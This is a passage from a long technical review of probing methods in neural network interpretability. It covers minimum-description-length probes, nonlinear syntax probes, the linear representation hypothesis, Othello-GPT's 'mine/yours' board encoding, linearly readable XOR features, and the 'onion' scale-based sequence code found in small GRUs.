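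Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined accuracy and effort in a single number, the length of a code for the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the paper's online code, she sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a probe that learns from few examples produces a short code.

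They tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. ELMo's layer 0 contains word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
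| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can depend on context. But the code for the random tags was about 1.7 times as long. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code was never shorter. A different code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. Training with this code also removed unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1, 55 and 35 units remained in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

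Description length treats nonlinear codes more fairly than a rule that allows only linear probes. The best logistic probe performs at chance on the four points on a line, so each label takes a full bit to encode, the same as with no probe. A small nonlinear probe could learn the pattern from a few examples and shorten the code drastically. If the labels were random, it would have to memorise them, which would take many more bits. The result still depends on the researcher's choices. *Pareto Probing* points out that researchers can make a favoured kind of probe look simple by choosing in advance how many bits the weights take to encode. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) shows that the method is still in use.

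### A nonlinear probe for syntax

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to make a probe nonlinear without making it larger. They started from Hewitt and Manning's structural probe of 2019, which learns a matrix B such that the distance between two words' transformed hidden states, D = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖, approximates the number of steps between the words in the syntax tree. An algorithm then builds a tree by joining the closest words. White and colleagues replaced D with a distance d based on a radial basis function, where σ is a fixed scale:

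d² = 2 − 2 exp(−D² / 2σ²)

The new probe has the same number of parameters as the linear one. On multilingual BERT it recovered more of the tree's edges in all six languages tested. The share rose from 57.96 to 62.77 per cent in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 per cent in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* still cites the result as a case where linear probes miss structure.

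The formula does not support that conclusion. d increases whenever D does, so for a given matrix B both probes put all pairs of words in the same order. The tree-building algorithm uses only this order, so the linear probe could recover any tree that the nonlinear one recovers with the same B. The improvement must come from how training chooses B. White and colleagues note that d levels off at large distances, so training concentrates on nearby words, which matter most for finding edges. The correlation between predicted and true distances, which also covers distant words, improved in only three of the six languages.

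Even the original structural probe is not a linear readout in the sense used here, because D² is a quadratic function of the hidden states. The experiment is good evidence that the training objective matters, but it does not reveal a code that the linear version could not recover.

### A probe as strong as the next component

White and colleagues suggested that their probe did well because its formula resembles attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a general rule in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They argued that to find out how much information a component could extract from its input, researchers should train a probe with exactly the same architecture.

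The quantity to estimate is then V-information, the most information about a property that any function in a chosen set V can extract. If V contains only linear readouts, the four points on a line carry zero bits of V-information about the feature, although their mutual information with it is one bit. The two quantities are equal if V contains every function. Under the principle, one chooses V by examining the network.

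Pimentel and colleagues tested for syntax with a probe shaped like a single attention head. It extracted from BERT up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the syntax tree of an average English sentence, and far less from an untrained network. A more constrained version, similar to the structural probe, reached only 23 bits. The tighter constraint therefore made the probe miss information that an attention head could have used.

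But none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree, though the tree might be spread across several heads. The principle gives an upper limit on what a component uses, and Pimentel and colleagues say they do not know how close that limit is to actual use.

It also leaves the researcher to decide what counts as a component. One step of Siegelmann and Sontag's network reads only the top bit of the stack, so a probe that copied a single step would miss all the deeper bits. To reach the tenth bit, the probe would have to pop the stack nine times, as the network does.

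### What remained open in 2022

Researchers had not agreed on how to measure a probe's complexity or how to choose a probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a principled family of nonlinear probes should stay the same under any affine change of coordinates, such as rotating, stretching or shifting the space, because networks that compute the same thing can use different coordinates. The set of all quadratic functions meets this condition. Quadratic probes could read the four points, the disc and ring, and the exclusive-or, but not feature A from the digit code with values 0 to 3, which requires a cubic probe.

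None of these methods could show that a network uses what a probe finds. Belinkov recommended interventions for that purpose, but once researchers stopped assuming linearity in causal tests, they faced the same dispute over how much freedom to allow.

The experiments also had no known answer to check against, because nobody knew how ELMo or BERT encoded grammar. A nonlinear probe could have scored better because the encoding was nonlinear, because the probe was more powerful, or because of better training. Distinguishing these explanations would require a network whose encoding researchers could work out completely.

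## The linear hypothesis and the exceptions that turned out linear, 2022 to 2024

A small transformer trained on the board game Othello stores the board linearly. Its code had first seemed nonlinear because a nonlinear probe beat a linear one. The linear probe did worse because the network stores a slightly different description of the board from the one the probes were trained to predict. The result drew attention because interpretability researchers were coming to rely on the assumption that networks store concepts as directions.

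### The working assumption

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* with popularizing the phrase, and counted two new papers that used it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

The idea behind the linear hypothesis predates its name. In the word vectors of the 2010s, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen". But this kind of arithmetic worked inconsistently. A set of vectors called GloVe solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

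Linear probes supplied much of the early evidence for the linear hypothesis in language models. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), Gurnee and Tegmark used them in 2023 to read places and dates from Llama 2, and the result held when they reworded the prompts. Steering experiments went further by testing whether models use linear directions in their hidden states. Researchers add a fixed vector to these states while the model runs and watch how the output changes. Turner and colleagues shifted the text of GPT-2 XL from negative to positive this way, and Tigges and colleagues found a single direction that controlled the sentiment of a model's output.

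Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find directions that nobody had specified in advance. In 2023 they found interpretable latents in the small model Pythia-70M, including one for words beginning with "w". In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge.

Researchers also had reasons to expect models to represent features as directions. Each layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron can pick out any combination of features that lie along directions. Theorists also proved that training on next-token prediction promotes linear structure. Their proofs apply only to the last layer, though, while experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

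All three methods look for directions, so they could keep succeeding without showing how much a network stores in other ways. Some searches did fail. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map could take a country to its capital, but not a company to its chief executive. Linear maps tended to work for pairs that often appeared together in the training data.

### The weak and strong forms

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two claims that researchers often conflated. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since finding many linear features is little evidence that the rest are linear.

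Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the strong form, but pointed out that some safety plans depend on it. One plan is to list all of a model's features and check that each is safe. This would miss anything the model represents in another way, including knowledge it doesn't store as a feature. A chess-playing network might move its knights correctly using various circuits and rules of thumb, without any activation that represents how knights move.

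Lee and colleagues restate the strong form without "the vast majority", so a single nonlinear feature would refute their version. The same feature would be little evidence against a claim about most features, and refuting that claim would require some way of counting a network's features. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it claims only that some features are linear, and its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

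### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs far away, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, such as A4, and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. They also trained a network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent,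 so it can't simply have memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, while the best nonlinear probe, which had one hidden layer, got 1.7 per cent wrong. On a network with random weights, no nonlinear probe got fewer than 25 per cent wrong, so the probe could not have been computing the whole board from the moves by itself.

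Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board state that the probe decoded. They adjusted the hidden states by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, and the network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

This was much better evidence than the earlier work on grammar had offered, and it pointed to a nonlinear code. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) reports that Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing the board from simpler linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

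Nanda settled the question over a weekend by looking at individual neurons. Some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 during odd moves, and to the opposite colours during even moves. Black and White alternate, so both patterns were the same position for the player about to move. The network represented each disc as belonging to that player or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

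Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, retrained the linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty":

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The new directions also worked for steering. Nanda and colleagues counted two kinds of error: illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. Measured against a board with one disc flipped, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without an intervention. The gradient method reduced this to 0.12, and simply adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" reduced it to 0.10. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board that influenced the network's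 moves, and reported that the network used it mainly about halfway through its layers.

The network's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often had the legal moves right before the layer where the full board became readable, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

### Why the labels mattered

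For a square with a disc on it, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let o be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. There are four cases:

| Disc belongs to | Player to move | o | t | Colour | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | Black | +1 |
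| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | White | −1 |
| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | White | −1 |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | Black | +1 |

In every row c = o × t, so colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A disc is white when it belongs to the opponent or White is about to move, but not both.

Suppose the network stores o and t along separate directions. Because color is the exclusive-or of the two, no weighted sum of o and t separates the black cases from the white ones. If both players move equally often and own equally many discs regardless of whose turn it is, a linear probe does no better than a constant guess.

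The linear probes still got about three-quarters of squares right because they could recognise empty ones. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right for 53 per cent plus half of the remaining 47, or 76.5 per cent. Li and colleagues' best linear probe scored 79.6 per cent and Nanda and colleagues' scored 75, so the probes had apparently learned very little about colour.

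If t is fixed, the problem disappears, because c equals o on Black's moves and −o on White's. Nanda found that a linear colour probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was nearly perfect, and that it worked reasonably well on the other moves with its output reversed. When a probe is trained on all moves, the two opposite relationships between c and o occur equally often and cancel.

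Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe was computing colour itself from ownership (o) and turn (t). This takes only two hidden units per square, which can compute |o + t|, equal to 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The random-weights control showed that the probe could not compute the board from scratch, but it could not rule out this explanation, because a network with random weights has no ownership feature for the probe to use. The interventions could not rule it out either, because gradient descent could flip a disc's colour by moving the hidden state along the ownership direction.

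Ownership also suits the task better because the rule for a legal move, stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", is the same for both players. A network that tracked colour would need one version of the rule for Black and another for White.

### The exclusive-or puzzle

The Othello result suggested that a linear probe fails on an exclusive-or that isn't useful for the network's task. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that linear probes often can recover such exclusive-ors from large language models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that a model with two linear features might also represent their exclusive-or linearly, for no obvious reason. Marks had thought this absurd and set out to disprove it.

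Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe on layer 14 of Llama 2 13B detected almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both, though there is no evident reason for a model to compute this exclusive-or. Probes for the exclusive-or also succeeded on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The baseline is 75 per cent, because a probe that detects whether at least one of the two features is present already gets the exclusive-or right in three of the four cases.

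This raised a problem for probes in general. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a, with values +1 and −1, on data where an unrelated feature b is always absent. Let x be the model's feature for the exclusive-or of a and b, which equals a when b is absent and −a when b is present. In the training data a and x are identical, so the probe relies on both. When b is present, x reverses, and if the two features have the same strength they cancel and the probe's accuracy drops to chance. Any feature that never varied in training could cause this failure, yet real probes often work on new kinds of data.

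A difference in strength between a and x would resolve the conflict. If x has s times the strength of a, a probe that separates the classes by the widest margin weights a and x in the ratio 1 to s. Its score is proportional to a(1 + s²) in training and a(1 − s²) once b appears, so the sign stays correct whenever s is below 1. With s = 1/2, the probe keeps 60 per cent of its training margin and makes no mistakes unless there is noise. Marks did find that the exclusive-or accounted for much less of the variation in the hidden states than either original feature, and the discussion turned to why.

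One explanation is that exclusive-ors are a by-product of other computation, and that any neuron that mixes two features can produce one. Suppose a neuron receives a + b, where each feature is +1 or −1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is 2 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, which equals (1 + a + b + ab)/2. A linear readout can subtract the terms in a and b, because both are readable elsewhere, leaving the product ab, which is −1 exactly when the features differ.

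Marks tested a simple version of this by shuffling Llama's weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two no longer exceeded 75 per cent. Something about the trained weights therefore mattered beyond random mixing. Fabien Roger separately tested small random networks and found that exclusive-ors became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

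Marks favored the explanation that a trained model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with combinations of *a* and *b*, and that a probe can add up these weak correlations. Another commenter suggested that features interfere with each other. If the same attention heads carry information about both *a* and *b*, the model's representation of *a* will change slightly when *b* is present. Others thought that early layers might compute many combinations that later layers could use.

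In further tests on Pythia-70M, probes for the exclusive-or beat 75 per cent accuracy only in the last layer, at step 16,000 of training. One researcher tried a similar experiment on an unnamed internal model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes read each feature with over 90 per cent accuracy but never got above 75 per cent on the exclusive-or. The effect is clearly real in Llama 2 13B, but these results do not support the claim that every model shows it for every pair of features.

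Theoretical work on the by-product explanation followed. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied how a network can compute, for every pair of features at once, whether both are present. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to do this for all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, using 1,000 neurons and with three inputs active at a time. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights, and a weighted sum of their outputs can approximate any yes-or-no function of the two inputs, including exclusive-or.

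Newgas's networks may also explain why ordinary probes still generalise. In one worked example, reading a single input takes combined weights of at most 4 on each kind of neuron, while reading the exclusive-or takes weights of up to about 13. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either will mostly rely on the single input, though Newgas notes that some penalties can reverse this. The networks did not use this solution when ten or more inputs were active at once.

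It is less clear that this happens in Llama. Newgas got a similar result with the first layer frozen at random weights, but shuffling Llama's weights made the exclusive-or unreadable. This may be because the toy networks had a single layer and clean inputs, while noise builds up over 14 shuffled layers.

Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent is linearly readable in the network. Whose turn it is probably is too, since some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of these two features, yet linear probes recovered almost nothing about it.

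### Looking for the right variable

A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable, even when the network stores everything linearly. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In their physics example, a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation, but Newton's law uses the squared distance, so the network may represent the quantity the calculation requires.

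If researchers can redefine a feature after a probe fails, they can protect the linear hypothesis from almost any result. The relabelling in Othello had support besides the probe's accuracy, since it matched the rules of the game and gave directions that researchers could use to steer the network's moves. An exclusive-or that a probe reads from Llama has no such support, and may not affect what the model does.

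A practical check is to split the data by a second variable, such as whose turn it is, and train a separate linear probe on each part. If both probes succeed but point in opposite directions, the target may be an exclusive-or of two linear features or a magnitude code. In a magnitude code, for example, four points might lie on a line, with the feature present at −1 and +1 and absent at −3 and +3. The negative and positive halves then need probes that point in opposite directions.

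Relabelling makes the Othello board linearly readable but does not do the same for the points on the line. In Othello, reversing the colour labels on White's moves gives ownership, which one linear probe can read on every move. Reversing the labels of the positive points gives "absent, present, absent, present" from left to right, and no single threshold can separate the present points from the absent ones.

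## How a small recurrent network stores a sequence at nested scales, 2024

In August 2024 Csordás and colleagues reported a code that a linear readout cannot recover, even though the right variable to look for is obvious, unlike in Othello. They trained recurrent networks to repeat a list of tokens, which required storing the token at each position. The smallest networks stored the list as an onion representation, which uses the same directions for every position and marks the position by scale.

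### The task and the network

The network reads one to nine tokens, each drawn at random from 30 symbols, followed by a special token that marks the end of the list. It must then output the list in the same order. There are about 20 trillion possible nine-token lists and only a million training sequences, so the network can't succeed by memorising whole lists. Decoding is autoregressive, so each output token becomes the next input. Apart from those tokens, the network has only its hidden state to use when producing the list.

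The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced as a simpler alternative to the LSTM. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the GRU's weighted average of its old state h and a candidate state u as

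new h = (1 − z)·h + z·u

The network computes the candidate u from the current input and the old state. The update gate z has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each unit, recomputed at every step. A unit keeps its old activation when its gate is 0 and takes the candidate value when its gate is 1. A reset gate controls how much of the old state enters u. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs over LSTMs to have only one state vector to analyse, since an LSTM carries two from step to step.

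### How closing gates set the scale

After repeated updates, the final state is a weighted sum of all the candidates. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) derived this for the LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* and noted that it extends to GRUs. In a GRU, a token's weight is the value of z when the network read it, multiplied by the value of (1 − z) at each later step.

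With a constant gate, the newest token has the largest weight. If z is always 0.5, for example, three tokens end up with weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. To give the first token the largest weight, the gate has to close as the list goes on, and it has to close quickly. A gate that only falls from 0.5 to 0.4 gives the first of two tokens a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.4. The following values are enough to make each weight 0.4 times the one before:

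| Token | Gate when read | Later factors (1 − z) | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.714 × 0.897 | 0.641 |
| Second | 0.286 | 0.897 | 0.256 |
| Third | 0.103 | none | 0.103 |

Csordás and colleagues plotted the gates of a trained network with 64 units and found that they closed gradually and together. In a network with 1,024 units, individual gates closed sharply at different times. Each closing gate froze its unit, so different units stored different positions. The gradual pattern in the smaller network suggested the onion representation, which the researchers then tested by editing hidden states.

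The weighted-sum description is simplest if each candidate depends only on the current token, but a GRU's candidate can also depend on the previous state. Levy and colleagues removed that dependence from LSTMs and found little or no loss of performance in language modelling, question answering, parsing and translation. This makes the simplification plausible, though they did not test GRUs or the repeat task.

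### Storing and peeling a list

To isolate the idea, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model without gates. It adds the first token's vector to its memory at full size, the second scaled by 0.4, the third by 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. Training adjusts only the token vectors and the output layer. The model reached perfect validation accuracy in all five training runs.

The arithmetic is easiest if the token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The list (b, a, a) then becomes

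b + 0.4a + 0.16a = b + 0.56a

When the output phase starts, the model resets its scale to −1 and shrinks it by the same factor as before. Each token that it outputs comes back as an input, and this time the model subtracts it:

| Memory | Largest coefficient | Output | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| b + 0.56a | 1, for b | b | b |
| 0.56a | 0.56, for a | a | 0.4a |
| 0.16a | 0.16, for a | a | 0.16a |

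The second step depends on the scale as well as the token. If the model removed everything in the direction of a, it would delete the third token together with the second. The toy model keeps the current scale in a separate variable, whereas a GRU must store it in the same hidden state as the list.

Each output is itself a linear readout. The nonlinearity comes from picking a winner and feeding it back.

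### Why the factor must stay below one half

Peeling works only if the next token to output has a larger coefficient than any other symbol. The worst case is a list in which all the later tokens are the same, because their contributions then add up along one direction. If the current token has scale 1 and each later scale is γ times the previous one, the later scales add up to at most

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

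This is less than 1 only when γ is below 0.5. With γ = 0.4 the later tokens add up to at most 2/3, so the current token always wins. With γ = 0.6, the list (b, a, a, a) becomes b + 1.176a, and the model wrongly outputs a first. (For lists of at most nine tokens the exact limit is slightly higher, at about 0.501.)

A factor close to one half also leaves little room for noise. At γ = 0.49, the current token's lead over the rest can be as small as 4 per cent of its own scale, compared with 33 per cent at γ = 0.4. But a smaller factor stores the last tokens at smaller scales. The ninth token has a scale of 0.0033 at γ = 0.49 and 0.00066 at γ = 0.4.

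### Why a linear readout fails

With two positions and a factor of 0.4, the coefficient of a can take four values:

| First token | Second token | Coefficient of a |
|---|---|---|
| Not a | Not a | 0 |
| Not a | a | 0.4 |
| a | Not a | 1 |
| a | a | 1.4 |

A threshold at 0.7 separates sequences whose first token is *a* from the rest. No single threshold can do this for the second token, because that token is *a* at 0.4 and 1.4 but not at 0 or 1.

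Using the coefficients of the other symbols does not help. Suppose a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weight w_a for a and w_b for b, is meant to be high when the second token is a. It must be higher for (a, a) than for (b, b), so w_a must be larger than w_b. It must also be higher for (b, a) than for (a, b), so w_b + 0.4w_a must be larger than w_a + 0.4w_b. This requires w_b to be larger than w_a, which contradicts the first condition. Computing one sum per symbol and picking the largest fails for the same reason, because the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

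A readout can have a high AUC despite this failure. If the two tokens are independent and all 30 symbols are equally likely, the coefficient of a has an AUC of 0.97 for detecting a in second place. Most of the negative examples do not contain a at all, so the readout can score well by detecting the token without its position. Among lists that contain a exactly once, the AUC is 0, because a has a coefficient of 0.4 in second place and 1 in first place.

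One nonlinear step solves the two-position case. Subtracting 1 from the coefficient whenever it exceeds 0.7 leaves 0.4 if the second token is a and 0 if it is not, and a threshold at 0.2 separates these. With a third position, the values alternate again. The coefficient is 0.16, 0.56, 1.16 or 1.56 if the third token is a, and 0, 0.4, 1 or 1.4 if it is not. The coefficient of a is in effect a base-2.5 digit code that records which positions hold a, much like the stacks of the 1990s.

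*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for linear readout. It describes a state as a sum of token vectors, each combined with a vector for its position, and reports that GRUs trained to reverse lists fit this description closely. A linear procedure recovers every token exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The position vectors in the toy onion don't meet this condition, because they are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16, which are multiples of each other.

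A GRU does not have to follow the toy model this strictly. Its units can shrink at different rates, which makes the positions less alike and gives a linear readout differences it can use. The proof that linear readouts fail therefore applies to the toy model, and only experiments can show how badly they do on a trained GRU.

### Turning the state into separate features

Although the tokens overlap in the hidden state, a nonlinear function can separate them. Csordás and colleagues define an encoder that first runs a peeling probe on h to get the tokens p₁ to p_L. It then looks up a learned vector E for each token and computes a remainder r:

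F(h) = (E[p₁], …, E[p_L], r), where r = h − s₁E[p₁] − … − s_L E[p_L]

Here s₁ to s_L are the scales of the positions. The inverse is only a weighted sum. Given features f₁ to f_L and the remainder, it returns

h = r + s₁f₁ + … + s_L f_L

The toy state b + 0.56a has the features b, a and a, with a remainder of 0. To change the third token to c, one replaces the third feature and applies the inverse. The result is b + 0.4a + 0.16c, which equals the original state plus 0.16(c − a). Writing to an onion representation is therefore addition, as it is for a linear code, but one has to know which token to remove, and finding that out requires peeling.

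The researchers attribute some reconstruction loss to their probe, which was about 98 per cent accurate. In these formulas, however, the remainder makes up for any misreading. If the probe reads the list as (b, a, c), the remainder is 0.16a − 0.16c, and the inverse still returns b + 0.56a exactly. The error matters only for edits, because replacing the supposed c with d would leave 0.16a − 0.16c in the state.

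The onion representation is more complicated than a set of linear features, each of which is a single vector. It requires a dictionary of token vectors, a scale for each position, and a probe that decodes and removes tokens in the right order.

### When the direction also changes

Later work suggests that scale may be only part of the code in some networks. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a 128-unit LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. They measured how much each sound changed the network's state. Later sounds changed it less in the trained network, but the change stayed flat across positions in untrained ones, so the decay is learned rather than a side effect of the network's design.

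The same sound changed the network's state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones, a pattern Momeni and colleagues call a spiral. When they edited the state to replace one sound in a real word, the network produced the intended non-word 72 per cent of the time if the edit included a rotation, compared with 63 per cent for the onion formula. Most of the gain came from the fourth position onward, where the scales are small and close together.

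They studied only one trained network, so the spiral may not be typical. But it shows a network can combine the two ways of marking position, with scale separating neighbours and direction helping to separate tokens that are further apart. They suggest testing whether the rotation grows towards a right angle as networks get larger, which would turn the spiral into a code with a separate direction for each position.

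### Limits of the code

A network can read the tokens in an onion representation only in order. Reading the fifth token requires removing the first four, so the representation is poorly suited to looking up arbitrary positions. Csordás and colleagues note that it suits recall in the original or the reverse order. The order depends on whether the oldest or the newest token has the largest scale.

A mistake on one token also carries over to the next. If the toy model misreads the first token of b + 0.56a and subtracts a, the memory becomes b − 0.44a, so the model outputs b in second place instead of a.

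Numerical precision limits the length of the list, as it limits the depth of a stack. In bfloat16, adding less than 0.0039 to 1 still gives 1. With a factor of 0.4, the eighth token has a scale of 0.0016. If each symbol had a single axis, the toy model would therefore lose the eighth token whenever it was the same symbol as the first. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless report that their GRUs easily learned onion representations in bfloat16. They suggest that many redundant units may together provide precision that a single unit lacks. They do not know how many tokens such a code can hold.

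## The tests that found the onion representation

Csordás and colleagues found the onion representation after two simpler explanations failed. They first expected the GRUs to store each position of the list in its own part of the hidden state. That failed for most network sizes, so they tested whether the GRUs stored pairs of neighbouring tokens instead. Neither explanation fitted the smallest networks, so they then considered a code based on magnitude.

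The researchers trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units. All the networks learned the task. A list counted as correct only if every token was right, and accuracy on new lists averaged 95 per cent at size 48, 97 per cent at size 64 and 100 per cent at the larger sizes. The 5,000 test lists had to differ from all the training lists, so almost all of them had between four and nine tokens. Only 27,930 different lists have three tokens or fewer, and the million training lists included nearly all of these short lists.

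### One subspace per position

In the simplest linear account, each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses. Csordás and colleagues looked for such subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search, which learns where a network stores a variable by training interchange interventions to succeed.

Suppose the target output is (b, d, a, c) and the researchers want to test positions 1 and 3. They make a base list by replacing the tokens at those positions with random ones, giving, for example, (x, d, y, c). They make a source list by replacing the tokens at the other positions instead, giving (b, k, a, m). The network reads the two lists separately. If positions 1 and 3 have their own subspaces, copying the contents of those subspaces from the source state into the base state should make the network output (b, d, a, c).

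The search learns a rotation of the hidden state, because a subspace need not line up with individual units. It also learns to assign each rotated dimension to one position or to none. The subspaces can therefore differ in size, which makes sense because every list has a first token but only some have a ninth. The unassigned dimensions can hold other information, such as the length of the list. The GRU's weights stay fixed during the search.

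This table gives the percentage of lists that came out exactly as intended, for this test and the two that followed:

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspaces for pairs of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion intervention | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The two largest sizes fit the linear account well, and the two smallest don't fit it at all. But a failed search doesn't show that a code is nonlinear, because a rotation preserves angles and so the search can find only subspaces that are perpendicular to each other. If a network stores positions along directions that overlap, copying one position disturbs the others, even though a linear probe may still read them all. This seems to have happened in the 256-unit networks, where copying subspaces worked for 18 per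 cent of lists but a linear probe read 89 per cent correctly.

### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

The networks at sizes 128 and 256 repeated their lists perfectly, so they had to store them somehow. Csordás and colleagues next considered whether a network might store the list (b, d, a, c) as the pairs (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). This would suit a network that receives its own outputs as inputs, because after producing d, it could look up the pair that starts with d and output the second member, a.

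Pairs cannot be the whole explanation. In the list (b, d, b, a), two pairs start with b, and the pairs do not determine which to use first. About three-quarters of random nine-token lists contain at least one repeated token, so the networks must also have some way of handling repeats. The researchers acknowledge this but do not identify the mechanism.

Under this account, the intervention must replace both pairs that contain a token to change it, so the source list must also match the intended output at the neighbouring positions. Copying pairs worked for 1 per cent of lists at size 64, 54 per cent at size 128 and 97 per cent at size 256.

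The pair test was easier to pass than the single-position test because it changed one token per list, while the position test changed about half of them, but this difference is probably too small to explain the result at size 256. If each replacement in the position test worked or failed independently, an 18 per cent success rate with about three replacements per list would mean that each one worked a little under 60 per cent of the time, still far below 97 per cent.

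### Adding a scaled difference

Neither linear account explained the networks with 48 and 64 units, whose gradually closing gates suggested a code based on scale. Csordás and colleagues tested this with what they call the onion intervention. To replace the token at position j, it adds a scaled difference of two token vectors to the hidden state h:

s_j = g·γʲ + β·j + b

h′ = h + s_j·(E[new] − E[old])

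E is a learned dictionary with one vector for each of the 30 tokens. The scale s_j and the four learned quantities g, γ, β and b each have a separate value for every unit, and all multiplications are unit by unit. The main term is g·γʲ, which shrinks by a constant factor from one position to the next when γ is between 0 and 1. The unchanged network then receives the edited state h′ and should output the original list with one token replaced.

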